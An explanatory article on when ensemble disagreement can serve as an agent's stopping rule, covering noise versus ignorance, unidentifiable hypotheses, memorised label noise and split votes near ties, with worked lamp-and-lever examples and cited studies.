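# Model disagreement that more data does not remove: noise, unidentifiable hypotheses and when an agent can stop

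## What does it mean for a set of models to disagree?

An ensemble, or committee, is a set of models of the same thing whose predictions are compared. Its members can be models fitted to the same data, each from a different random start or on a different subsample, or hypotheses drawn from a single probability distribution. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2021) explains that similar predictions across the members suggest that the learner's uncertainty about the best hypothesis is low, and scattered predictions suggest that it is high.

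Disagreement therefore shows where new data would be useful. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training a committee of models on the same examples, then asking a teacher to label an input on which the committee splits evenly. An agent can also use disagreement to decide when to act. It keeps several models of its world, gathers data while they disagree, and acts once the disagreement falls below a threshold. Until then it falls back on a default action, such as waiting or asking a human.

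The rule sounds cautious and cheap. Whether it ever lets the agent act depends on what the models disagree about.

### A lever, a lamp and a tank

In this example, an agent can pull a lever on a machine. Each pull lights a lamp, red or green, at random. The probability of red is the same on every pull, but the agent does not know what that probability is. Pulling the lever may also corrode a sealed tank inside the machine, but nothing the agent can observe depends on the tank's condition.

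After each pull, the agent uses Bayes' rule to reweight its hypotheses. It multiplies the current probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed colour under that hypothesis, then rescales the products to add to one, which gives the posterior. Suppose the agent starts with two equally probable hypotheses about the lamp, that the probability of red is 0.5 or that it is 0.8, and the first pull comes up red. The products are 0.25 and 0.40, so the posterior is about 38% for the 0.5 hypothesis and 62% for the 0.8 hypothesis. If the lamp is fair, further pulls reverse this ordering. Ten reds after twenty pulls are about 87 times as probable under 0.5 as under 0.8, which leaves the 0.5 hypothesis with nearly 99% of the posterior.

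Now take two hypotheses about the tank, one that pulling corrodes it and one that pulling does not. Both give the same probability to every possible sequence of colours. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their probabilities by the same number, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. An agent that starts at even odds on the tank is still at even odds after a million pulls.

So the agent's models can differ about the lamp's probability, which the agent can learn by pulling the lever. They can differ about the next colour, which remains uncertain even to someone who knows the probability exactly. They can also differ about the tank, and pulling the lever gives the agent no information about that.

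### The rule in use

The rule is most explicit in active learning, where a program chooses which examples a human should label. *An Intrinsic Stopping Criterion for Committee-Based Active Learning* (Olsson and Tomanek, 2009) describes the standard loop. The program fits a committee of models to the labelled examples, has each member label the unlabelled pool, picks the items that look most informative, asks a human for the correct labels, and refits the committee. It repeats these steps until the pool is empty or a stopping criterion is met. One common criterion is a threshold. In the version that *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (2019) describes, learning stops when every item left in the pool has an uncertainty below a value the user has chosen.

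Olsson and Tomanek note that the committee hardly ever reaches full agreement on the items that the loop selects. Instead of requiring it, they stop when the committee agrees at least as much on the most informative remaining item as it does on a separate validation set.

In robotics, the same idea determines whether learned models or an expert should act. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, trained ten neural networks to copy an expert who balances an inverted pendulum. The networks get control only where the variance of their proposed actions is below one threshold and their average action is within another threshold of the expert's; otherwise, the expert acts. The expert was deterministic, so the training labels contained no noise, which is about as favorable a setting as the rule can have. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*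 (2020) can similarly defer at any step to a mentor, who then picks the action.

The rule has returned in a new form in work on language models. A common way to make a model's answers more reliable is to sample several and take the most frequent. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) belongs to a line of work that saves computation by stopping the sampling once the answers agree enough, and *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) derives a stopping point from prior information about how answers tend to be distributed. Other systems have several models debate one another. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), about a fifth of these systems continue until every model gives the same answer.

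Repeated answers can also agree before the reasoning has finished, so their agreement shows only that the answer is stable for the moment. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested 3,520 rules that repeatedly probe an unfinished chain of reasoning for its current answer and stop when the probes match. None of the rules passed any of the three tests set in advance. One rule saved 32% of the tokens, but one in nine of its stops gave an answer that the same chain of reasoning would later have dropped.

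### Four things to compare

These systems do not all compare the same model outputs, so "the models disagree" means little until we know which outputs a system compares. There are four main candidates.

An agent can compare sampled outcomes by drawing one simulated colour from each model and checking whether the colours match. Stopping rules based on repeated language-model answers also compare samples, but the samples usually come from one model.

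An agent can measure disagreement by taking each model's mean prediction, a single number, and computing how far apart these numbers are. The variance in EnsembleDAgger measures this kind of disagreement, since each network proposes one action for each state.

An agent can compare the models' full predictive distributions, which include every probability each model assigns. For a lamp with two colours, this adds nothing to comparing means, because the probability of red determines the probability of the other colour. With richer outcomes, models can have the same mean but different distributions. For example, if one model predicts a brightness of exactly 5 on every pull and another predicts 0 or 10 with equal chances, their means are identical but their distributions do not overlap. In *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains*, Steck and Jaakkola (2002) measure disagreement between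 full distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Or it can compare votes. Each model names the label or action it favours, and the agent counts. Olsson and Tomanek use vote entropy, which for a committee of k members is

−(1 / log k) × Σ (V/k) log (V/k),

where V is the number of members voting for a given option and the sum runs over the options. It is 0 when the vote is unanimous and 1 when every member picks something different. A two-to-one split among three members gives 0.58.

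The choice matters more than one might expect. Here are three pairs of models of the lamp, with a vote on which colour to bet on:

| Probability of red in the two models | Chance that one sampled colour from each differs | Gap between predicted means | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 0 | no preference |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 50% | 0.02 | split |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 42% | 0.3 | both red |

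The two models with the largest gap between their predictions vote for the same colour, and the colours sampled from them differ least often. The models at 0.49 and 0.51 vote for different colours, although the gap between their predictions would hardly matter to anyone placing a bet. A threshold on one of these measures therefore can't replace a threshold on another.

### Noise, ignorance and what the data cannot reach

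Statisticians usually sort uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, is randomness in the outcome itself, and it remains even when the true model is known. Epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, is uncertainty about which model is true. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a person who is equally unsure whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. The person can end the doubt about the word by looking it up, but can't do the same for the coin.

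They add that the difference may not matter to an agent that must decide immediately, and some Bayesians cite this as a reason to ignore it. The difference does matter when the agent can delay or gather more information, as an agent that waits for its models to agree can.

Many writers go further and define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also use that description, but concede that the meaning of "reducible" seems blurry on closer inspection. For example, two classes that overlap when the learner measures one feature may separate completely when it measures a second, so what counted as noise becomes something the learner could have known. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a related disagreement about models that are too simple for their task. Some researchers call the resulting error aleatoric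 because no amount of data removes it within that class of models, while others reject that label because a better class would remove it.

The tank is a problem for the definition by reducibility. Uncertainty about whether the tank corrodes is plainly ignorance, since anyone who knew would have no doubt left, but no number of lever pulls reduces it. In statistics, a set of hypotheses is identifiable if different hypotheses give different probabilities to what the agent can observe, so that unlimited data would single out the true one. The lamp's probability is identifiable, but the two tank hypotheses are unidentifiable because they give the same probability to everything the agent could observe. Identifiability depends on the sensors as well as the hypotheses. If the tank had a window, the agent could easily tell the same two hypotheses apart.

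Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, using a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data come from one place, where the labels are fair coin flips whatever the hidden bit is. The learner has to predict the label in another place, where it equals the hidden bit. A billion training examples leave the learner exactly as unsure as it was with none, but one observation from the other place reveals the bit. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and the means of collecting data. He divides uncertainty into noise, ignorance that more of the same data would remove, and ignorance that only data from a different source would remove. The sealed tank is an extreme case of the third kind, since the agent has no other source.

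### Splitting the uncertainty into bits

A standard way to quantify noise and ignorance uses entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. If an object is equally likely to be either of two colours, the entropy of its colour is 1 bit, and if its colour is certain, the entropy is 0.

To get the total uncertainty of an ensemble, average the members' predicted probabilities, weighting each model by its posterior probability, and take the entropy of the result. This total always splits into two parts:

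H(Y) = Σ w(m) H(Y | m) + I(Y; M)

Here Y is the outcome, M is the unknown true model, and w(m) is the weight of model m. The sum is the average entropy within the models, which is the uncertainty that would remain on average if we learned which model is true. The last term is the mutual information between outcome and model. It is zero when all models with nonzero weight make the same prediction, and it grows as their predictions spread apart. Researchers usually interpret the within-model average as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, a practice that *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) traces through the recent literature.

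If two equally weighted models of the lamp both give red a probability of 0.5, their average prediction is 0.5 and the total entropy is 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. If one model gives red a probability of 0 and the other gives it 1, the average prediction and total entropy are unchanged, but each model is certain of the colour. The average of the models' own entropies is then 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

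| Probability of red in the two models | Total entropy | Average within-model entropy | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 0 and 1 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

Somebody who saw only the averaged prediction could not tell these three ensembles apart. The agent can, and the difference has a practical meaning. Steck and Jaakkola show that the mutual information equals the expected information gain, the amount by which seeing the outcome should reduce uncertainty about the models. With models at 0 and 1, a single pull reveals which is right. With both at 0.5, the colour carries no information about the models at all. (Both terms have their critics: *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) shows that they can be poor estimates of what endless data would leave or remove.)

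If one of the same two models is certain that the tank corrodes and the other is certain that it does not, the total entropy is 1 bit, the average within-model entropy is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. These figures are the same as for the lamp when the models give probabilities of 0 and 1. Observing the tank would provide an expected information gain of 1 bit, but the agent can observe only the lamp, which provides an expected gain of zero about the tank.

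### Why the rule may never fire

Query by committee was first developed in a setting without these problems. Seung and colleagues assumed that labels have no noise and that the problem is realizable, meaning the true rule is among the hypotheses the learner considers. In their simplest example, the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1 and is told only "higher" or "lower". Choosing the midpoint each time halves the remaining interval, so every question yields a full bit of information and the error shrinks exponentially. Steck and Jaakkola make comparable assumptions: the true distribution is in the model class, and no variables are hidden from the learner. Under conditions like these, more data can remove the disagreement, and it is sensible to stop once disagreement falls below a threshold.

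The machine with the lever violates those conditions in two ways. If an agent compares sampled colours, they will keep differing, about half the time if the lamp is fair, long after its models have learned the right probability. (An agent that seeks out disagreement can get stuck on such randomness, a trap known as the noisy TV.) An agent that compares full distributions avoids this problem. But if it also requires agreement about the tank, it stays one bit short of its threshold however many times it pulls the lever, and if the tank does corrode, each pull has made the corrosion worse. More data reduce only the disagreement that comes from learnable ignorance, but the rule assumes that all disagreement is of that kind.

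## Does irreducible noise keep models disagreeing?

Irreducible noise keeps models disagreeing if the agent compares outcomes sampled from them. If the agent instead compares the models' means, or measures how much it could learn from the next observation, noise only delays agreement, as long as the models average it out. Many neural networks don't average it out, and their predictions can keep differing as long as the data stay noisy.

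### Three measures after n pulls

Suppose the lamp varies in brightness instead of colour. Each pull gives a reading equal to a fixed mean plus fresh noise from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with variance s². The agent knows s² and has to estimate the mean, starting from a flat prior, which gives every value equal weight.

The average of n independent readings has variance s²/n. With a flat prior, the posterior for the mean is therefore a Gaussian centred on that average, also with variance s²/n. The agent's ensemble consists of means drawn from this posterior.

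Take two of these means. They are independent draws, so their variances add, and the gap between them has variance 2s²/n.

If each model simulates a reading by adding new noise to its mean, that reading has variance s²/n + s². The difference between the two simulated readings has variance 2s²(1 + 1/n), which is always above 2s².

The expected information gain from the next real reading is, as before, the total entropy minus the entropy due to noise. A Gaussian with variance v has entropy ½ ln(2πe·v), in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The agent's prediction has variance s²(1 + 1/n), and it would have variance s² if the agent knew the mean. The gain is therefore

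½ ln(2πe·s²(1 + 1/n)) − ½ ln(2πe·s²) = ½ ln(1 + 1/n).

For s = 1, the three quantities are:

| Pulls | Variance of the gap between two drawn means | Variance of the gap between two simulated readings | Information in the next reading (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.02 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 2.0002 | 0.00005 |

After 100 pulls, the agent has estimated the mean to within about 0.1, and one more reading would barely change that estimate. Two simulated readings will still typically differ by about 1.4, even after a million pulls.

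Comparing full predictive distributions also works here. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two of the drawn models is the squared gap between their means divided by 2s², which averages 1/n.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The same reasoning appears in work on agents that explore without a task. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) measures disagreement as the variance of several models' mean predictions of the agent's next input. The paper argues that with enough samples this variance falls to zero even in a random environment, because every model's prediction converges to the mean of the next input. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that an exploration bonus based on information gain also goes to zero once the agent is certain enough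 about its environment. A bonus based on prediction error has no such guarantee in a noisy environment.

The models in the lamp example come to agree despite the noise because three conditions hold. The problem is realizable, meaning that one of the candidate models is correct; if all of them were wrong, they might not converge on the same answer. Every pull repeats the same situation, so all n readings help estimate the same mean. And the ensemble is drawn from an exact posterior, so its spread reflects only the uncertainty that the data leave.

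Neural networks often fail the last two conditions. For example, suppose a camera records an image with each reading, and the image is static unrelated to the brightness. No two images are alike, so every pull is in a sense a new situation.

A model that ignores the image still averages all n readings, but a nearest-neighbour rule finds the most similar past image and repeats the one reading that came with it. Its prediction is supposed to be a mean but is a single noisy outcome. If two such models have separate records, the gap between their predictions has variance 2s², however many pulls they have recorded.

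If the rule averages the k most similar cases instead, the variance is 2s²/k. The disagreement therefore depends on how many observations a model averages for each prediction, and collecting more data removes it only if k grows too.

### How networks memorise noise

Large neural networks can behave much like the nearest-neighbour rule, fitting every training label, including the accidental ones. They often have more parameters than training examples, and they can fit a training set perfectly even if its labels are random, as *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) recounts.

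Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, showed what happens to these accidents on new inputs. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and relabelled each picture "animal" or "object". They then changed each training cat's label to "object" with 30% probability, and trained a network until it made no errors on the training set.

The best possible classifier would classify every cat as an animal, since that is still the likelier label. But the trained network classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects, even though none of its training labels identified an animal as a cat. Its answers for other animals were largely unaffected. Nakkiran and Bansal describe such a network as close to a sampler because, for a given kind of input, it gives each answer about as often as that answer occurs in the training labels.

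If two of these networks make errors independently, they give different labels to 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of cats. Two networks that had learned the probabilities and output the more likely label would agree on every cat.

Nakkiran and Bansal do not expect a network that keeps fitting every training label to approach the best classifier, even as data and network size grow together. They base this expectation on their experiments, and they prove their conjectures only for the nearest-neighbour rule.

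Memorised noise can also make the split between noise and ignorance misleading. Suppose that 70% of the ensemble's networks assign probability 1 to a cat being an animal, and 30% assign probability 1 to it being an object. The total entropy is 0.88 bits, and all of it counts as ignorance because each network's own prediction has zero entropy. If every network had instead learned to assign 70% to "animal" and 30% to "object", the same 0.88 bits would have counted as noise. Mutual information therefore protects an agent from noise only if the individual networks' probabilities reflect that noise.

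The example assumes that each network memorises different noise. This is true of networks with separate training sets. Networks with the same training set share the same wrong labels, but those labels can affect each run's predictions on new inputs differently. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) tracked this effect during training in 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 20% label noise. The boundaries between classes varied more from run to run while the networks were fitting the noisy examples. With further training the effect of those examples shrank, so the amount of disagreement depends partly on when training stops. *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks* (2022) also found that networks disagreed more when labels were noisy. Its method, DisagreeNet, uses the disagreement to estimate how noisy a dataset is and to filter out suspect labels.

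### Bootstrapping: the right amount of noise, or too much

Bootstrapping is a common way to make ensemble members differ. Each member trains on its own random resample of the data, or on labels that are randomly changed separately for each member. Because the noise in their training data differs, it might seem that the members would always disagree.

For models that average, adding noise to each member's labels is the correct way to build an ensemble. In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) analysed linear regression with Gaussian noise of known variance. They gave each member labels with extra noise of the same variance as the real noise, and pulled each member towards its own random draw from the prior. With the right weights, the members are then draws from the exact posterior. In the lamp example, extra noise of variance s² on each of n readings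 moves a member's average by an amount with variance s²/n, which is the posterior variance, so the disagreement reflects real ignorance and shrinks with more data.

Leaving out both ingredients causes the opposite problem, because linear models trained on the same data are then identical. The ensemble agrees perfectly even after only a handful of noisy readings, and an agent that relied on that agreement would act at once.

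Dwaracherla and colleagues also found that bootstrapping, which adds noise to the labels, helps substantially when the signal-to-noise ratio varies a lot across inputs. When the ratio is the same for all inputs, tuned random priors alone can do as well. Their lower bound on the mismatch between the true posterior and an unbiased ensemble that uses only priors does not go to zero as data accumulate, unless the ratio is equal in every direction of the input space.

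With the nearest-neighbour rule, bootstrapping makes disagreement permanent. A resample drawn with replacement leaves out about 37% of the original examples. Two members therefore copy their answers from different neighbours about 54% of the time, and the average squared gap between their predictions is about 1.1s², however much data the agent has collected.

### How far do separate training runs disagree?

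Networks disagree a good deal even without added noise. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), reruns of the same training procedure on three image datasets gave substantially different predictions, including on images that the networks classified correctly.

In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and counted how often their predicted labels differed on new images. Networks that differed in both their data and their random starts disagreed on 34.8% of images and had a test error of 33.6%. Training both networks on the same data lowered disagreement only to 30.7% when they differed just in their random start, with a test error of 33.7%, and to 30.2% when they differed just in the order of the examples.

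They also proved that disagreement and error are equal on average if the ensemble's votes are calibrated, meaning that among images where 70% of networks vote for a label, that label is correct 70% of the time. With two classes, if a share q of the networks votes for one class, two random networks disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Calibration means that class is correct for a share q of such images, so a random network is also wrong with probability 2q(1 − q).

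If networks disagree as often as they err, their disagreement can't fall below the minimum possible error. No classifier can predict a random label, so these networks will keep disagreeing about noisy inputs. But networks that learn well can disagree less often than they err. If 30% of cats carry the wrong label and every network labels every cat "animal", the networks never disagree about cats, but 30% of their answers don't match the labels.

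Kirsch and Gal (2022) made the main correction in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showing that the disagreement rate depends only on the ensemble's averaged prediction. The rate equals 1 − Σp², where p is the averaged probability of each label. A 70–30 split gives a rate of 42% whether the split comes from noise or from ignorance. The rate therefore measures total uncertainty, and Kirsch and Gal expect most of that uncertainty to be noise on data like the training data.

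They also tested the calibration condition with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration was worse on images where the networks disagreed more, and worse still on images from a different source. Checking calibration requires labels for the new data, and with those labels one could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this circularity in the final version of their paper. Disagreement still nearly matched error in the new experiments, but calibration does not fully explain why.

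The networks had few examples to learn from, and more would probably have reduced much of their disagreement, so these results don't show that a third of CIFAR-10 labels are noise. Counting votes also exaggerates small differences. *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) points out that disagreement between hard decisions and disagreement between output distributions can behave very differently when networks have low confidence, as with networks trained on a tenth of ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

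### Adding label noise on purpose

A cleaner test keeps the inputs and the amount of data fixed while shuffling more and more of the labels. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) did this in steps of 10%, from none to all. One of the methods it tested was an ensemble of ten networks with different random starts. On CIFAR-10, the mutual information stayed fairly steady as accuracy fell, though it still had a minor correlation with the noise. The mutual information dropped when all labels were random, because there was nothing left to learn.

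They repeated the test on ImageNet with three networks, shuffling 0, 25, 50 or 75% of the labels, and compared three measures of disagreement. Each figure below is the strength of the correlation between one measure and the accuracy lost to noise. A measure that ignores noise should score near 0.

| Measure of disagreement | Correlation with the effect of noise |
| --- | --- |
| Mutual information | 0.015 |
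| Variance between models | 0.635 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of models | 0.687 |

The variance's dependence on noise is expected, because 2s²/n also depends on s² when the number of readings is fixed. The divergence result is less expected, because in the Gaussian case the divergence averages 1/n at any noise level. Four noise levels and a single run are thin evidence, though. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of a change, and these figures omit the direction.

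Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, measured how much label noise changes model disagreement. They replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Their ensembles were 50 draws from an approximate posterior over a network's weights. For each noise level, they divided the percentage change in mutual information, which measures disagreement, by the percentage change in average within-model entropy. A ratio of 0 means that noise doesn't change the measured disagreement, and a ratio of 1 means that both quantities change by the same percentage.

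The ratio never exceeded 0.04 when Toure and Stephens trained the whole network as a Bayesian model, but it was between 0.74 and 1.83 when they froze a pretrained network and put a Bayesian layer on top. Both results are for CIFAR-10 or easier data and the same kind of approximate posterior, so the difference seems to come from the training. They suggest that the frozen network's features were not trained to represent uncertainty, and that the Bayesian layer cannot make up for this.

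de Jong and colleagues ran into the same problem with ordinary ensembles. They fine-tuned three networks from one set of pretrained weights, and the estimates of noise and ignorance became almost impossible to tell apart, with each responding strongly to changes in the other. The measured disagreement was also much smaller overall than for networks trained from scratch. This is an awkward combination for an agent with a threshold, because such an ensemble may pass the test simply because its members started out as the same network.

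Mutual information can withstand heavy label noise, in some cases affecting half the labels, but networks that memorise their labels can make that noise look like ignorance. These findings are compatible because they concern different training methods and different outputs. Nakkiran and Bansal looked only at hard decisions from networks trained until they fitted every label. The label-noise experiments don't show whether disagreement keeps falling as noisy data accumulate, because they vary the noise at a fixed amount of data. An agent that waits for agreement needs to know this.

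### Which thresholds can an agent rely on?

A threshold on sampled outcomes is unsafe. In the Gaussian example, any threshold below 2s² would keep the agent waiting forever, and a threshold slightly above 2s² requires knowing the noise variance very precisely. With s = 1 and 100 pulls, ignorance contributes only 0.02 of the total of 2.02, so a 1% error in the estimated noise variance is enough to hide that contribution.

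A threshold on the gap between means is safe for models that average over more and more observations, and it is in the units that the decision depends on. Suppose a typical gap of 0.1 in brightness would make no difference to what the agent does. The agent then needs 2s²/n to be at most 0.01, which takes 200 pulls if s = 1 and 20,000 if s = 10. The number of pulls needed grows in proportion to the variance of the noise, but it is always finite.

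Expected information gain is safe under the same condition, and its usual estimate, mutual information, had the weakest link with noise of the measures in the ImageNet test. However, the formula ½ ln(1 + 1/n) doesn't contain s, so the agent stops after the same number of pulls however noisy the lamp is. With s = 10 and 100 pulls, the next reading is expected to yield only 0.005 nats, but two drawn means still typically differ by 1.4. Small gains can also add up, and going from 100 pulls to 10,000 yields 2.3 nats. An agent that needs to know the mean itself should therefore also check the gap between drawn means.

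Divergence between full distributions is a safe measure of disagreement in the Gaussian case, but the ImageNet result is a reason to test it on real networks before relying on it. Votes are safe if one option is clearly better and the networks have not memorised noise. Near a tie, the networks' votes can stay split even when their probabilities almost agree.

For neural networks, the designer can test any of these measures before trusting a threshold by shuffling different shares of the labels, training the ensemble on increasing amounts of data, and plotting the disagreement. If disagreement keeps falling at every noise level, the models are averaging the noise out. If it levels off, and the plateau is higher when more labels are random, the networks are probably memorising the noise, and the agent could wait forever for them to agree.

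## Why can votes stay split after the probabilities agree?

Models that almost agree can still vote for different options when those options are nearly equally good. If two options are exactly tied, a committee's votes can stay split however much data the agent collects, even as the members' probabilities become nearly identical.

### A lamp at exactly one half

Suppose each committee member votes green if it estimates the lamp's probability of green to be above ½, and the true probability is exactly ½.

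After n pulls, let g be the fraction that came up green. For large n, g is approximately Gaussian, with mean ½ and standard deviation 1/(2√n). With a flat prior, the posterior is approximately Gaussian too, with mean g and the same standard deviation. The share of members voting green is the part of this posterior that lies above ½:

share of green votes ≈ Φ(z), where z = 2√n × (g − ½)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. z is also a standard Gaussian variable, because it measures how many standard deviations g lies from its mean. Applying Φ to such a variable gives a uniform distribution, so the share of green votes is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the value of n.

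For example, 5,050 greens in 10,000 pulls give z = 1, and 84% of members vote green. With 500,500 greens in a million pulls, 84% still vote green, although the members' probabilities are now ten times closer together.

If a share q votes green, the chance that two random members vote differently is again 2q(1 − q). Averaged over a uniform q, this is 2 × (½ − ⅓) = ⅓, so at any large n two members disagree a third of the time on average. *Inference for Batched Bandits* (2020) proves a matching result for two options with unknown means. The posterior probability that the first is better tends to 0 or 1 if the means differ, and to a uniform random number if they are equal.

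An agent that waits for a large majority can still get one by luck. For any large n, a committee of k freshly drawn members is unanimous with probability 2/(k + 1), which is 18% for ten members. If the agent redraws ten members after every pull, it will soon see a unanimous vote by chance.

A very large committee makes such luck rarer. Suppose the agent stops only when 97.5% of the votes are on one side. Let D be the number of greens minus the number of reds after n pulls, so z = D/√n. Stopping then requires D² to be at least about 3.84n. For a fair lamp, Wald's identity implies that the expected value of D² when the agent stops equals the expected number of pulls, if that number is finite. But the stopping rule makes the expected value of D² at least about 3.84 times the expected number of pulls, so the expected number of pulls must be infinite. The agent still stops eventually with probability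 1, but the winning colour is no more likely to appear than the other.

### How large a gap settles the vote?

If the true probability of green is 0.6, the members' probabilities converge about as fast as before, but their votes converge too. The table uses the Gaussian approximation.

| Pulls | Typical gap between two members' probabilities | Members voting differently, truth 0.5 | Members voting differently, truth 0.6 |
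| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.10 | 33% | 19% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 33% | 11% |
| 200 | 0.05 | 33% | 3% |
| 400 | 0.035 | 33% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 33% | almost none |

The votes settle once the posterior is narrow compared with the gap between the true probability and ½. The posterior's width shrinks as 1/√n, so the number of pulls needed grows as 1/gap². If the true probability is 0.51 instead of 0.6, the agent needs about 100 times as many pulls, or roughly 20,000 to bring the disagreement between votes down to 3%. At 0.501 it needs about two million.

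The same scaling appears in work on bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown average payoffs. In *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, Kalvit and Zeevi (2021) state that telling two means apart takes about 1/gap² samples. For a procedure that discards losing arms one by one, *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) derives an upper limit of 64 × variance/gap² pulls of a losing arm, times a logarithmic factor.

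### Query by committee when labels are noisy

Seung and colleagues' query by committee draws its members from the version space, the set of all hypotheses that fit every label so far. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) analyses a committee of two. The learner takes an input from a random stream and draws two hypotheses from the version space. If they predict the same label, the learner moves on to the next input. If they differ, it asks a teacher for the label and removes every hypothesis that predicted a different one.

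The learner stops after a long enough run of agreement. With n labels requested so far, a tolerated error ε and a tolerated chance of failure δ, the run has to be longer than

(1/ε) × ln(π²(n + 1)² / 3δ).

For an error of 1%, a 5% chance of failure and 20 labels, this is about 1,030 inputs in a row. Agreement is good evidence here because the true rule is also in the version space. Given what the learner knows, the true rule is a random draw from that space, just like the two members, so the members differ from each other as often as they differ from the true rule.

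The argument holds only for labels without noise, and Freund and colleagues list noisy labels as an open problem. In the "higher" or "lower" guessing game, one false answer removes the part of the interval that contains the number, and no later answer restores it.

A learner can avoid this by keeping a posterior, because a false label then makes the true hypothesis less probable without eliminating it. But the votes still split mainly near the decision boundary, where the more likely label changes from red to green and the two labels are often almost equally likely. *Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) therefore calls most active learning strategies "noise seeking" on many natural problems.

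*Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 1999) adapted the method to noisy outcomes. It uses the example of a machine that flips coins of many colours, each colour with its own probability of heads. The learner pays to see a flip and wants to predict the likelier side for each colour. Suppose four committee members put one coin's probability of heads at 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55, and another's at 0.48, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. The vote entropy is 1 for the first coin and only 0.81 for the second, although the second coin's probabilities are much further apart. This makes sense when the learner only has to predict the likelier side, because the committee already leans clearly to heads on the second coin.

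They recommend buying flips of colours with few past flips or with estimates near 0.5. But a fair coin's estimate stays near 0.5. With a committee of two, the learner would go on buying about a third of a fair coin's flips, on average, and never predict them better than chance. Their simulations don't show this problem. With 50 or 100 colours and randomly generated probabilities of heads, the share of flips the learner bought fell exponentially. Exactly fair coins are very unlikely under that set-up, and one or two nearly fair ones among so many colours would hardly affect the total.

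### The region of disagreement

Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning*, worked out how much noise slows this kind of learning. He tracks the region of disagreement, the set of inputs on which at least two remaining hypotheses predict different labels. The learner asks for labels only inside this region.

How fast the region shrinks depends on the disagreement coefficient. For each distance r, some hypotheses differ from the best one on at most a share r of inputs, and at least two of them differ from each other on some larger or equal share. The coefficient is the largest ratio of that share to r, over all r. For thresholds on a line with evenly spread inputs, the ratio is 2, since a threshold can be off by r in either direction.

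Without noise, a roughly fixed number of labels halves the region, so the error falls exponentially. With noise, even the best hypothesis has some error rate ν, and the general bounds on the excess over ν fall only as ν/√n after n labels. Halving the excess then takes four times as many labels. Hanneke reports that no learner can improve on this rate for every distribution with the same ν. Balcan and colleagues cite the equivalent lower limit, which is of order ν²/ε² labels for an excess error of ε. If ν is 10%, cutting the excess error from 1% to 0.1% raises this limit from on the order of 100 labels to 10,000. Noise-free binary search needs about three more labels for the same improvement.

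These are worst cases, and it matters a lot where the noise is. Suppose a dial on the machine sets the lamp's probability of green, which is 0.1 when the dial is below some unknown position and 0.9 when it is above. A tenth of the labels are "wrong" at every setting, but neither probability is close to ½. Hanneke proves that the excess error then falls exponentially again, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent.

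If the probability of green instead rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the dial turns, labels near the point where the probability is ½ give little information about where the boundary is. The excess error then falls roughly as 1/n, compared with n^(−2/3) for learning from random examples.

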